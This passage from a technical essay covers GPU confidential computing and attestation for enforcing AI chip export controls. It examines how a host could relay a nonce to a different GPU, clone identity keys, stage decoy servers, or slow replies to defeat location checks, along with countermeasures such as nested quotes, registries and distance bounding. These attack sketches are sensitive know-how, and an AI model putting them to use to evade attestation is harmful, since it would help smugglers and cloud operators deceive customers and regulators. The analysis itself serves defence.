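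On the command path, the driver encrypts each command but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes the number of elements in the message, and a count above one can reveal the type of command. The pointers that mark the next message to read or write are also unprotected. A host that altered them could reorder, repeat or skip commands, although it could not read or rewrite the commands themselves. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

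The timing leak is smaller. Over one CVM's lifetime, they recorded 453 reads and 3,941 writes through the GSP, 4,394 transfers in total. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones.

SEC2's hardware can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends to report that it has finished scrubbing are unprotected. The host cannot forge an erase command, because the driver signs those, but it could tamper with the completion signal, which might lead the driver to treat memory as erased too early. On the unified-memory path, the host could point SEC2 at a queue of its own making, but SEC2 should still reject any command without a valid signature.

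None of these leaks gave the host a session key, so none would let a different GPU take over the session. They reveal the timing of a job, and some allow interference with it. The evidence is thinnest for the CUDA path, which carries the patient records and the program that processes them. Nvidia's CUDA software is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues could see only that it fetches session keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They inferred from this how it probably protects the data, and they label the inference speculation.

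### The stage between customer and CVM

The hospital still needs a secure channel to the right CVM. CENSUS built one by hand because Intel's service for checking CPU and GPU evidence together did not yet work on Google's cloud. The method uses the report-data field of the CPU's signed attestation, which Intel calls a quote. Software in the CVM can fill this field with any 64 bytes.

1. The customer sends a nonce to a server program in the CVM.
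2. The program creates a new key pair and a TLS certificate for it. It requests a quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the report-data field.
3. The customer checks the quote, then connects over TLS and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
4. The program runs the GPU attestation and returns the result over that connection.
5. If the result is acceptable, the customer uploads the job over the same connection.

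The private key for the certificate never leaves the CVM, so the customer's connection must end inside it. But the server program generates the nonce for the GPU and passes on the result, so the customer depends on that program to query the GPU in its own machine.

The customer also has to trust the driver, because it is one end of the SPDM session and the GPU's attestation does not cover it. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the session set-up while the GPU's report remained valid. The check on the driver has to come from the CPU side, for instance from a quote that covers a hash of the whole system disk.

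### Four premises and a borrowed report

The hospital's reasoning has four premises:

1. *Freshness.* The GPU report contains a nonce drawn for this check.
2. *Genuine GPU.* A real H200 in confidential mode signed the report.
3. *Genuine CVM.* A real CPU signed a quote for the CVM at the other end of the hospital's connection.
4. *Link.* The GPU that signed the report shares its session keys with the driver in that CVM.

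These premises imply that the GPU in the report will receive the data. The nonce, signatures and certificates support the first three premises, but the customer cannot check the link between the CPU and the GPU in the same way, because the GPU report does not identify which CPU is using the GPU.

Suppose a cloud company starts a genuine CVM on a server whose H200 is in unprotected mode, and keeps a second H200 in confidential mode in another building. When the hospital asks for GPU evidence, a program in the CVM forwards the nonce to the second H200 and returns its report. The nonce is fresh, and the CVM and the reporting GPU are both genuine, but the patient records go to the unprotected H200.

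The trick requires a dishonest program inside a genuine CVM, and there are several ways to get one there. The CPU measures what the CVM loads at startup, but operators often add software later. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) point out that the startup measurement omits program packages downloaded after boot. Their paper, *C8s*, presents a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. The design closes this gap by including in the measured configuration a list of permitted packages or a key that must have signed them. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running CVM, so their system measures the individual application and releases secrets only to it.

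In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues subverted the CPU's attestation, then got a genuine GPU report from a different computer accepted as if it came from their own. The check on the CVM premise passed even though the premise was false. Their result shows that an attacker who can defeat the CPU's attestation does not need to break the GPU's. The next section covers the extraction of CPU keys.

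### Nesting the GPU report in the CPU's quote

An obvious fix is to have the CPU sign the GPU's report. Manifold Labs does this on Targon, its cloud platform, which runs on machines with anonymous owners and uses Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for CVMs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), from Manifold Labs and Intel, describes the process. A network checker called a validator sends the CVM a nonce. Software in the CVM collects Nvidia's attestation of all the attached GPUs, combines it with details of the machine, and puts the result in the quote's report-data field. Targon's key service has Intel verify the quote, then compares the CVM's measurements with the expected values and checks the GPU attestation. If any check fails, the platform immediately stops sending work to the machine.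 The process repeats about every 72 minutes.

A GPU report contains 64 hashes, which is far too much for a 64-byte field, so the field presumably holds a hash of the combined data while the data itself travels alongside. Leaving out the machine details, the quote then has this form:

*Q* = Sign(*sk*_CPU, *M* ‖ H(*n* ‖ *R*))

*M* is the measurement of the CVM's software, *n* is the nonce, *R* is the GPU report, and ‖ means concatenation. Once the CPU side has signed *Q*, the host cannot pair it with a different GPU report, because the hash would no longer match. A host that collects a valid CPU quote and a valid GPU report from separate machines will therefore fail the check.

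But nesting does not by itself prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. The CPU side signs whatever 64 bytes the software in the CVM supplies, without checking where they came from. The formula shows that software in a CVM with measurement *M* had the report *R* after the validator drew *n*. That software could have received *R* over the internet from a GPU in another country, and *Q* would still be valid.

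Nesting establishes the link only if three more conditions hold. The software behind *M* must accept a report only from the GPU with which its own driver shares session keys. *M* must also cover everything that could interfere with that software, including the driver and anything an administrator could add later. Finally, the owner must be unable to forge the CPU's signature. If all three hold, the SPDM handshake binds the GPU to the driver, the quote binds the driver to the verifier, and the nested hash protects the GPU report on its way out of the CVM. The verifier should require its nonce in both *R* and the quote, because otherwise the software could wrap an old GPU report in a new quote.

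Targon's design partly meets the condition on software. Each CVM's disk has its own encryption key, which the key service releases only if the firmware, the kernel and the startup files have the expected measurements. This stops an owner from mounting the disk and editing the attestation software.

The 72-minute interval between checks is only a limited weakness, because a GPU swapped in just after a check lacks the session keys and cannot continue the job. Honest CVM software would have to run a new handshake with the replacement and could check it then. Re-attestation is more useful for finding machines whose software has changed or whose certificates Nvidia has since revoked than for catching swaps.

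Targon also ties each CVM to an internet address. The key service records the address at the first successful attestation and rejects later requests from any other address. If the address changes, the CVM becomes permanently unusable. The check makes it harder to copy a CVM to another site, but an owner who controls the network at the registered address could forward its traffic to a machine elsewhere.

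### Who may touch the hardware

The three designs make different assumptions about physical attacks. Patidar and colleagues give the adversary full physical control of the machine but assume that the Intel and Nvidia hardware protections still hold. Schambach and colleagues assume an adversary who can carry out physical attacks such as memory probing. Asad and colleagues, who cite the TEE.fail attack, hold that current hardware cannot withstand someone with physical access, so they require the customer to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it.

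A hospital can often accept that condition, but the export authority cannot, because it is checking the party that houses the machine.

Session binding does little for the authority. If the owner moves the whole server abroad, the CPU and GPU move together, their nested quote stays valid, and a relay in Malaysia can pass it on. A substituted H200 would also complete a normal handshake with the driver. Session binding would help if the authority wanted to inspect what a chip was computing, because it would need to know that the inspected program was running on the licensed chip.

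### Several GPUs in one session

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so a customer often rents a server with eight. The first releases of Nvidia's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM. A later mode called Protected PCIe lets one CVM use several, and Targon runs its machines this way. The driver must set up a protected connection to each GPU, and the verifier must check a report from each one. The verifier should also confirm that the device identifiers differ, because otherwise a dishonest operator could present one good GPU's report eight times.

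The GPUs in such a server also exchange data over fast connections called NVLink, which run through dedicated switches. According to a 2025 Nvidia presentation that Gu and colleagues cite, Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap the links or switches might read or alter the data passing between GPUs.

This weakens session binding on Hopper. Suppose the hospital's model spans two H200s. The driver encrypts the patient records for the first GPU, which processes them and sends the intermediate results to the second over NVLink. No cryptographic key ensures that the GPU receiving them is the attested one. The customer has to trust the server's wiring and the people with access to it.

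Full protection would need a separate set of keys for each pair of GPUs, which means 28 sets for a server with eight GPUs. The sending GPU would encrypt the data into a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy it from there and decrypt it. CENSUS found that the copy engines' design allows transfers between GPUs, but that Nvidia had not enabled them in the confidential-mode software of early 2025. Nvidia plans to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell, according to Gu and colleagues.

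In the reverse arrangement, several CVMs share one GPU. Confidential mode ties a GPU's protected memory to a single CVM, as Asad and colleagues explain, so sharing works only if the hardware divides the chip into partitions. Nvidia's design gives each partition its own driver and keys. CENSUS tried to enable partitioning on its Google test machine but could not, and it did not establish whether the cause was the cloud service, the hardware or the software. Without partitions, programs from several customers can share a GPU only by running inside the same CVM, where only ordinary operating-system controls separate them.

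### Direct device assignment

Staging buffers require the driver to encrypt and copy everything in software, and each new kind of traffic could leave data exposed. Confidential computing is also slow for some jobs. Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on an H200, first in an ordinary virtual machine and then in a CVM with the GPU in confidential mode. The confidential set-up changed throughput by 62.8% for the smallest batches of requests and 35.0% for the largest. The test compared the entire set-ups, so it does not show how much of the change came from the buffers.

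A newer approach lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. It combines three standards. SPDM authenticates the device. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a CVM and leaves it. Intel and AMD each have a version for their CPUs, and Gu and colleagues describe the common sequence:

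1. When the host assigns a GPU to a CVM, a trusted security manager on the CPU side opens an SPDM exchange with a matching component in the GPU.
2. The security manager checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM.
3. The CVM decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it accepts, the hardware that controls devices' access to memory lets that GPU, and no unapproved device, reach the CVM's private memory.

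Direct assignment would support the link premise better. On Hopper, the link depends on a driver inside the CVM, and the customer has to verify both the driver and everything that could alter it. Under TDISP, the security manager authenticates the GPU and the CPU's hardware enforces the result. Someone could still submit a report from a GPU in another building, but that GPU would have no approved connection to the CVM's memory. Software in the CVM would reject the report if it accepted only evidence from the security manager.

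A remote customer would still need to learn the outcome. The security manager gives its evidence to the CVM, so unless the CPU's quote also records which device was approved, the customer again depends on the measured software to pass the evidence on accurately. An owner who could forge the CPU's quotes could fabricate the whole exchange. TDISP covers only the PCIe connection, so traffic between GPUs also needs NVLink encryption.

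Blackwell GPUs do not yet provide these benefits automatically. Citing the release notes for version 590 of Nvidia's driver, Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell both still used encrypted staging buffers. Linux added partial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with the rest planned for later releases. A verifier therefore has to check which mechanism a machine is using as well as which GPU it contains.

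## Cloned identity: when a key no longer proves which chip answers

A valid signature shows that something holding the private key answered the challenge. To conclude that the enrolled H200 answered, the export authority must also assume that only that chip can produce valid signatures. That assumption fails if the owner reads the key out of the hardware, someone kept a copy during manufacture, or a weakness in the signature scheme lets an attacker forge signatures from public information alone.

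### What a clone can do

Even an ordinary computer can pose as an H200 if it has the GPU's device identity key. It can generate an attestation key, certify it with the identity key and sign a report containing the authority's nonce. The report needs 64 believable measurements, but the clone can take the expected hashes from the reference values Nvidia publishes. The clone also passes the authority's check against the enrolled public key, because it holds the matching private key.

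Session binding doesn't protect against this either, because the clone can sign the SPDM handshake and derive the session keys. If a dishonest cloud company connected a clone to the hospital's CVM in place of the GPU, the driver would encrypt the patient records for the clone. The clone could then read them and send the computation to an unprotected GPU.

The hospital and the export authority face different kinds of key theft. The hospital accepts any genuine H200, so a key from any H200 would be enough to deceive it, even if the thief destroyed the chip to get the key. The authority has a list of enrolled keys, so the owner needs the key of the licensed chip itself, and has to extract it without breaking the chip, because the point of the fraud is to use the chip somewhere else.

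### Physical attacks the vendors exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper for Nvidia includes "basic physical attacks" in the threat model of confidential mode and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Basic attacks include "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory", which are devices inserted into a connection to read its traffic. The paper does not define sophisticated attacks, but opening the package to read the fuses would surely count.

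The DDR memory in that list belongs to the CPU, and Nvidia relies on the CPU vendors to encrypt it, but they do not make the same promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", the company's technology for CVMs. In response to the same research, by Chuang and colleagues, Intel stood by its "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". A customer who reads only Nvidia's paper could therefore expect a protection that the CPU vendors explicitly decline to offer.

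In the October 2025 TEE.fail research, Chuang and colleagues used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the key that certifies attestation keys on an Intel server CPU. Intel's own checks rated the machine "UpToDate", their best status. The key let the researchers fully clone the CPU's identity, because they could use it on any computer to sign reports about software that was not running in a TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 server CPUs, they recovered a signing key that belonged to a program inside a CVM, which breaks the CVM's secrecy but does not copy the CPU's identity.

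*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time for the Intel attack at about 15 minutes. According to the post, one of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The flaw will last as long as the hardware because Intel cannot change the memory encryption with an update.

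As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful extraction of a GPU's device identity key. The CPU result does not show that a GPU's key can be extracted, because it depended on access to memory modules outside the CPU's package, whereas the H100's memory and fused key are both inside the package. Chuang and colleagues did not need the GPU's key because they could use a genuine report from another machine.

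The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that the fuses are safe. A smuggler who succeeded would keep quiet, and academic researchers would have to risk very expensive chips to try. Confident estimates of an attack's cost also deserve some suspicion. Before TEE.fail, one published estimate put the equipment needed to observe server memory at around $170,000, at least 170 times what Chuang and colleagues spent. It remains unproven whether a determined owner can extract an H200's key.

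### Copies made before the chip ships

Nvidia says that it destroys every other copy of an identity key during manufacture, which implies that copies exist outside the chip at least briefly. A leak at that stage could be much worse than an extraction in a laboratory, which yields only one key for each chip attacked. A thief inside the factory's provisioning system might copy the keys of a whole production run without leaving a mark on any of the chips.

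A manufacturer can reduce this risk by having each chip generate its own key pair internally and export only the public key. Outsiders would still have to trust that the circuit works as described and that its random numbers are random.

The developer at Ritual suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of their CPUs' root keys, because provisioning requires them, and that the US government could compel the companies to hand them over in secret. The developer labels this as speculation, and Nvidia says the opposite about its GPUs. The US export authority might accept an American company holding spare keys, but a foreign government that wanted to use the same chips to check on American data centres would strongly object.

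A thief could also steal the key that the provisioner, the authority in the third certificate, uses to vouch for individual chips, and then certify H200s that never existed. The hospital would accept them, but the export authority would not, because their public keys would be missing from its list of enrolled chips. Enrolment does not protect the export authority from copies of real chips.

### Forging signatures from a public key

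Signatures with 384-bit elliptic-curve keys like the GPU's normally use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) on a standard curve called P-384. The private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on the curve:

*Q* = *dG*

*G* is a fixed, public point, and *dG* is the sum of *d* copies of *G* under the curve's addition rule. Computing *Q* = *dG* from *d* is quick, but the best general method known for recovering *d* from *Q* takes about √*n* steps, where *n* is the number of possible private keys. That is roughly 2¹⁹² steps for P-384 and 2¹²⁸ for the smaller curve P-256, both far more than any computer can perform.

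A fast way to compute *d* from *Q* would be more damaging than a physical attack, because the GPU gives its certificates, and therefore *Q*, to anyone who asks. An attacker could clone a chip without touching it, and could also compute Nvidia's private root key from its public key. A large quantum computer would make this possible, which is why the US standards institute, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. ML-DSA is the main one for signatures.

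The risk became less remote in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told the operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

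Engineers have tried to work out from the NSA's advisory which algorithms may be broken or weakened. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, pointed out that the advisory asks operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. He inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that P-384 "might" do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so he would expect the same list whether or not anyone had found a new attack.

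Hurst seems right to be cautious about what the public wording can establish. But even on Valsorda's more alarming reading, the GPU's identity key uses a curve that the NSA still accepts for now. The CPU's evidence could be more vulnerable, because Intel signs its quotes with keys on P-256. If attackers could forge those signatures, they could defeat the hospital's check on the CVM without any laboratory equipment, even if the GPU's key remained secure.

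### Keys that nobody can replace

A fused key is permanent, whereas a website can replace a weak key in an afternoon. Nvidia's white papers describe no way to give a GPU a second device identity key after it leaves the factory. The NSA warns that hardware roots of trust in general may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and that organisations may have to replace the hardware.

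New firmware might partly solve this problem. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret. If replaceable firmware performs this step, rather than the silicon, Nvidia could perhaps change it to produce an ML-DSA key instead. But the old identity key would still have to certify the new one, and an attacker who could forge the old key's signatures could certify a key of his own. The authority would need to record every chip's new public key while it could still trust the old signatures, and then reject the old signatures entirely.

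Hurst makes the same point about internet certificates. Adding a new root does not protect anyone who still accepts the old one, because an attacker can keep forging certificates under it. If one of its roots were broken, Nvidia would have to choose between dropping it from the verifier, which would make every GPU that could not obtain a new certificate fail attestation, and keeping it, which would let forged GPUs pass.

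Chips still in design can avoid the problem. Version 2 of Caliptra, the open-source security block, includes hardware for ML-DSA. This doesn't help chips already in use, such as an H200 installed in Malaysia.

### What a registry could notice

A stolen copy of a key is identical to the original, but how it is used might reveal the theft. If the export authority kept a registry of the time and apparent location of every answer from every enrolled chip, it could check the records for two kinds of contradiction, since one chip cannot be in two places at once.

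The simpler kind is an impossible journey. If answers at times *t*₁ and *t*₂ come from places a distance *D* apart, the chip must have travelled at a speed of at least

*v* = *D* / |*t*₂ − *t*₁|

Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen. If answers signed with the same key come from Kuala Lumpur at 9:00 and Shenzhen at 10:00, a single chip would have had to travel at about 2,500 km/h, nearly three times the speed of an airliner. In practice the speed limit for the test could be much lower, because moving a chip also takes time to remove it from one server and install it in another. The test depends on knowing where each answer came from, so an owner could confuse it by routing traffic through another country.

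The other contradiction is a single identity in two CVM sessions at once. In confidential mode, a GPU that is not partitioned belongs to one CVM, so two CVMs should never hold live sessions with the same identity. If they do, at least two devices have the key. Two attestations at the same time are not enough to show this, because the authority may challenge a GPU while a customer is using it.

Nvidia's attestation service does not seem to check for either. It rejects a repeated nonce, but a clone and its original would receive different nonces, so both would pass. Nvidia does not describe comparing sessions with one another. A registry would also miss many sessions, because customers can run the checks on their own computers.

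Now take the H200 with the licence for Malaysia. The owner extracts its key, puts the key on a small computer in the licensed data centre, and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. The authority sends one challenge every day for 180 days. The registry would record the following:

| What happened | Answers from Malaysia | Answers from Shenzhen | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU stayed in Malaysia | 180 | 0 | None |
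| A clone answers in Malaysia, and the GPU attests once in Shenzhen | 180 | 1 | Yes |
| A clone answers in Malaysia, and the GPU never attests in Shenzhen | 180 | 0 | None |

In the second case, the single answer from Shenzhen is reason enough to send an inspector. It falls between two Malaysian answers a day apart, so a single chip would have had to fly out, be installed in a server, attest, and return to its rack before the next check.

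In the third case, the registry holds the same records as it would for an honest owner, so the authority cannot use those records to catch the clone without also accusing honest owners. More frequent or less predictable challenges would not help, because the clone is always online.

A company that trains its own models on smuggled GPUs can run them in their ordinary mode and has no reason to let them respond to attestation requests. By not responding, it would lose only the ability to sell confidential computing to customers who check attestation.

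Some login keys use a counter to reveal copies. The key increases the counter at each login, and the website treats the login as suspicious if the number has not risen. A registry could instead give the chip a new random value at every check, to be returned at the next one. After the first check that only the clone or only the original answered, the other would hold an outdated value. This would reveal the copying if the original answered a later check, but there would again be no conflict if the original never came back.

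The authority therefore needs evidence from outside the registry. If customs officers seized the GPU in Shenzhen's port and switched it on, they could look up its public key in the registry and find that a chip with the same key had answered from Malaysia that morning. Without a lucky seizure like this, the authority needs a test that a chip with a copied key would fail, such as a check of the chip's physical fingerprint.

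### Revocation after a theft

Once someone discovers a clone, Nvidia can revoke the certificate. Every verifier that checks the certificate's status will then reject both the clone and the original, because they share one identity. This is fair if the owner made the clone, but an honest owner whose key someone else copied would be left with a working GPU that could never attest again.

Intel's CPUs offer better recovery. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a factory reset gives the platform a new instance identifier and invalidates any statement that an operator signed about the old one. An honest operator could reset a machine after a break-in and register it again, but a dishonest one could do the same and then extract the key again.

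Revocation also works badly against a method of stealing keys that succeeds on every chip of a model. Nvidia could revoke the keys it knew to be stolen, but the authority would have no reason to trust the rest. Revoking every key would empty the registry and disable attestation for thousands of honest customers.

Relying parties may get no warning of the attack. The CPU in the TEE.fail experiments had the best status Intel gives, and Intel treats the attack as out of scope, so the status of other machines did not change. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular CPUs known to be in physically secure places, or ask for proof of location, but both remedies assume that someone trustworthy is guarding the building.

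### Enclosures that destroy the key

If the owner can take the chip to a laboratory to extract its key, the manufacturer could try to design the hardware to erase the key when someone tampers with it. Engineers call this tamper response, and banks already use security modules that have it. Sensors surround the module's electronics, and the module erases its secrets if someone drills, cuts or opens the casing. A tamper-evident seal only leaves a mark for an inspector to find later, which is of little use if the owner never lets the inspector see it.

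Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to apply the idea to AI accelerators. A secure enclosure would hold the accelerator and an auditable processor that monitors how people use the accelerator. The enclosure's most valuable property for the authority would be that breaking in to copy the identity key would destroy the key. The chip would then stop answering, and the authority could ask why.

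An enclosure that erases the key when its sensors detect tampering would require Nvidia to change how it stores keys. A fused key remains in the silicon when the power is off, so an attacker can take as long as they need to work on it. A key that can be erased quickly would normally be stored in battery-backed memory, and the sensors would also need power, even while the chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. If the battery ran out, the chip would lose the key that identifies it.

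The enclosures would also be inconvenient for data centres. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the casing has to release all that heat without giving probes a way in. Technicians could no longer repair a board without the manufacturer's help. A false alarm would wipe the identity of an expensive, working GPU, and even at a rate of one false alarm per thousand GPUs per year, a fleet of 100,000 would have a hundred each year.

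No one seems to have published a test of such an enclosure around a data-centre GPU against a well-funded attacker. Even a perfect enclosure would only prevent someone from extracting the key. It would not help if a copy of the key had leaked from the factory or if the signature scheme were broken, and the owner could still move the whole sealed unit to another location.

### Decoys and false audits

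The smuggling cases reported so far have relied on simpler methods than cloning a chip's identity. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two that became public in March 2026. In one, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues over a scheme worth $2.5 billion. They allegedly diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and countries such as Malaysia, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. In the other, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and signed false certificates that the machines were not going to China.

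Kozlowskyj lists non-functional replica servers as one of the main loopholes in the export controls. A replica can fool an inspector who counts machines and reads labels, but it cannot sign a nonce. An inspector who connected a laptop to each server and compared the GPUs' keys with the register would detect it at once. Attestation would have been useful here even if a laboratory could eventually extract the keys.

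Better checks would give smugglers a reason to pay for better fakes, and they have money to spend. The servers in the second case cost about $227,000 each. Suppose, for illustration, that a method for extracting GPU keys cost $5 million to develop and $1,000 per GPU to use. For 750 servers with eight GPUs each, the method would add about $14,700 per server, or 6% of the price. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler must pay the $1,000 for each GPU but the development cost only once.

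A replica containing cloned keys would pass the inspector's cryptographic check. A timed calculation would expose a small computer holding eight stolen keys, because it cannot multiply large matrices nearly as fast as eight H200s, but the inspector would have to make sure the server was not sending the job elsewhere. The timing might also reveal cheaper GPUs in the slots. If the smuggler had installed other H200s and arranged for the server to sign with the stolen keys instead of the chips' own, it would pass both the cryptographic check and the speed test.

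## Location: what network delay can show

An H200 has no built-in way to determine its location, but network delay can limit how far away it could be, because its messages cannot travel faster than light. If a computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and receives the answer a few milliseconds later, the chip must be within a few hundred kilometres of that server.

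*Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed using landmark servers to enforce export controls. Brass and Aarne preferred network delay to GPS, which is much more precise but easier to fake. An owner could feed a GPS receiver false satellite signals inside the building, but to fake a short delay, they would have to make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

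### From milliseconds to kilometres

Suppose the chip is a distance *d* from the landmark. The challenge has to travel at least *d* to reach the chip, and the answer has to travel at least *d* to come back. The speed of light in a vacuum, *c*, is about 300 km per millisecond. In glass fibre, light travels at a fraction κ of that speed, and κ is about 2/3. The round-trip time ρ therefore satisfies

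ρ ≥ 2*d* / (κ*c*)

Rearranging gives an upper limit *r* on the distance:

*d* ≤ *r*, where *r* = ½ρκ*c*

In fibre, the signal speed κ*c* is about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. The measurement shows that the chip is within a disk of radius *r* around the landmark, but not in which direction.

Setting κ to 2/3 assumes that the signal travels through ordinary optical fibre. Microwave links and newer hollow-core fibres carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, and a well-funded owner could rent or build one. A cautious authority would therefore set κ to 1, which gives a limit of 150 km per millisecond of round-trip delay. That limit holds whatever equipment the owner uses.

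Suppose the licensed data centre in Malaysia is 30 km from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Over a straight fibre, the round trip would take 0.3 ms. Real cables bend and routers add delay, so say the fastest of many attempts takes 2 ms. If the signal went by ordinary fibre, the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. That rules out Singapore, about 300 km away, but not a strip of the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

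A second landmark can rule out Sumatra. Kuantan, on Malaysia's east coast, is roughly 200 km from Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark there gets an answer from the chip in 2.5 ms, the chip is also within 250 km of Kuantan. It must therefore be in the overlap of the two disks, which includes no part of Sumatra.

For a single landmark in Kuala Lumpur, the limits work out as follows:

| Fastest round trip | Limit in ordinary fibre | Limit at full light speed | Could the chip be in Singapore? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
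|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Yes | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes | Yes |

An answer within 5 ms would be excellent evidence that the chip is not in China, but poor evidence that it is in the licensed building, or even in Malaysia. Many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Moving a chip 25 km over that border would change the shortest possible round-trip time by at most 0.25 ms, which ordinary variation in network traffic could easily hide.

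### Slow replies

An owner can add delay by holding a message back or sending it on a detour, but cannot make it travel faster than light. If the owner adds a delay *a*, the disk's radius grows by ½*a*κ*c*, so the disk still contains the chip but locates it less precisely. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a chip nearby or far away.

Replies from an honest owner's chip can also be slow. Two networks in the same city sometimes exchange traffic only in another country. If messages between the Malaysian data centre and the Kuala Lumpur landmark went through Singapore, each would travel about 600 km, and the round trip would take at least 6 ms. The bound on the chip's distance would then be 600 km, although the chip was 30 km away. The authority should send many challenges and keep the shortest time to reduce the effect of temporary congestion,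 but this does not help if every message takes the indirect route.

The authority could make a fast reply a condition of the licence. The owner would then have to arrange a good connection to the landmark, and a missing or slow reply would lead to an inspection. This shares the burden reasonably, but a failed check would still not prove smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 450 a year for legitimate reasons. A smuggler could report diverted chips as broken, so the authority would need to ask for the broken chips.

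Commercial geolocation services usually estimate the most likely position from typical delays, so an owner can shift the estimate by adding different amounts of delay for different landmarks. If the authority instead treats each delay only as an upper limit on distance, added delay enlarges the disks of possible positions around the landmarks but never excludes the chip's true position, provided the landmarks are honest.

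### Signing the timed answer

Any device in the licensed building can answer a ping, the standard message for measuring network delay. An owner could ship the H200 to Shenzhen, leave a router behind, and pass a check based on pings alone. The chip therefore has to sign the landmark's nonce with a key that leads back to the enrolled device identity key.

Timing the signed answer also exposes a relay, because the detour from Malaysia to the H200 in Shenzhen and back would add at least 25 ms over fibre, or about 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. The check needs both the signature, which identifies the chip, and the delay, which limits how far away it can be. A cloned key would defeat both, as Tee and Happel also point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

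Signing takes time, which adds to the error. If the chip needs at least *s* milliseconds to sign, the authority can subtract that time:

*r* = ½κ*c*(ρ − *s*)

Suppose the network takes 2 ms and signing takes 22 ms. Without correction, the total of 24 ms gives a radius of 2,400 km, which reaches nearly to Shenzhen. If the authority knows that the chip never signs in less than 20 ms, it can subtract 20 ms and reduce the radius to 400 km. The remaining 2 ms of signing time accounts for 200 km of that radius.

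If the authority subtracts 20 ms from the measured delay for signing, but the owner has found a way to make the chip sign in 10 ms, the chip could be 1,000 km farther away than the authority believes. The authority has to subtract only the fastest signing time the chip can achieve under any conditions, including a faster clock or better cooling. Nvidia does not appear to have published this figure for its GPUs.

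Cryptographers avoid the problem with distance-bounding protocols, which move the slow signature out of the timed exchange. A simple version for a GPU would work like this:

1. Before the clock starts, the chip picks a random 128-bit number *m*, keeps it secret, and sends the landmark a signed hash of it.
2. The landmark starts its clock and sends a 128-bit nonce *n*.
3. The chip immediately returns *b* = *n* ⊕ *m*, where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit.
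4. The landmark stops its clock.
5. The chip reveals *m* and signs *n*, *b* and *m* together. The landmark checks the signature, the earlier hash and the arithmetic.

The timed step is now a single trivial operation. A relay in Malaysia cannot produce *b* because it does not have *m*. It could extract *m* early by sending the chip a made-up nonce, but the chip would then sign that nonce and the landmark would reject the result. The relay would succeed only if the made-up nonce matched *n*, which has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance.

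The host still has to carry the messages, and any delay it adds makes the disk larger. Nvidia would also have to add the protocol to the firmware and make sure the owner could not use other commands to learn *m*.

### Measurements on rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the distance bound on machines they rented as ordinary customers. They also checked whether the disks could rule out "decoys", cities where the machine was not located.

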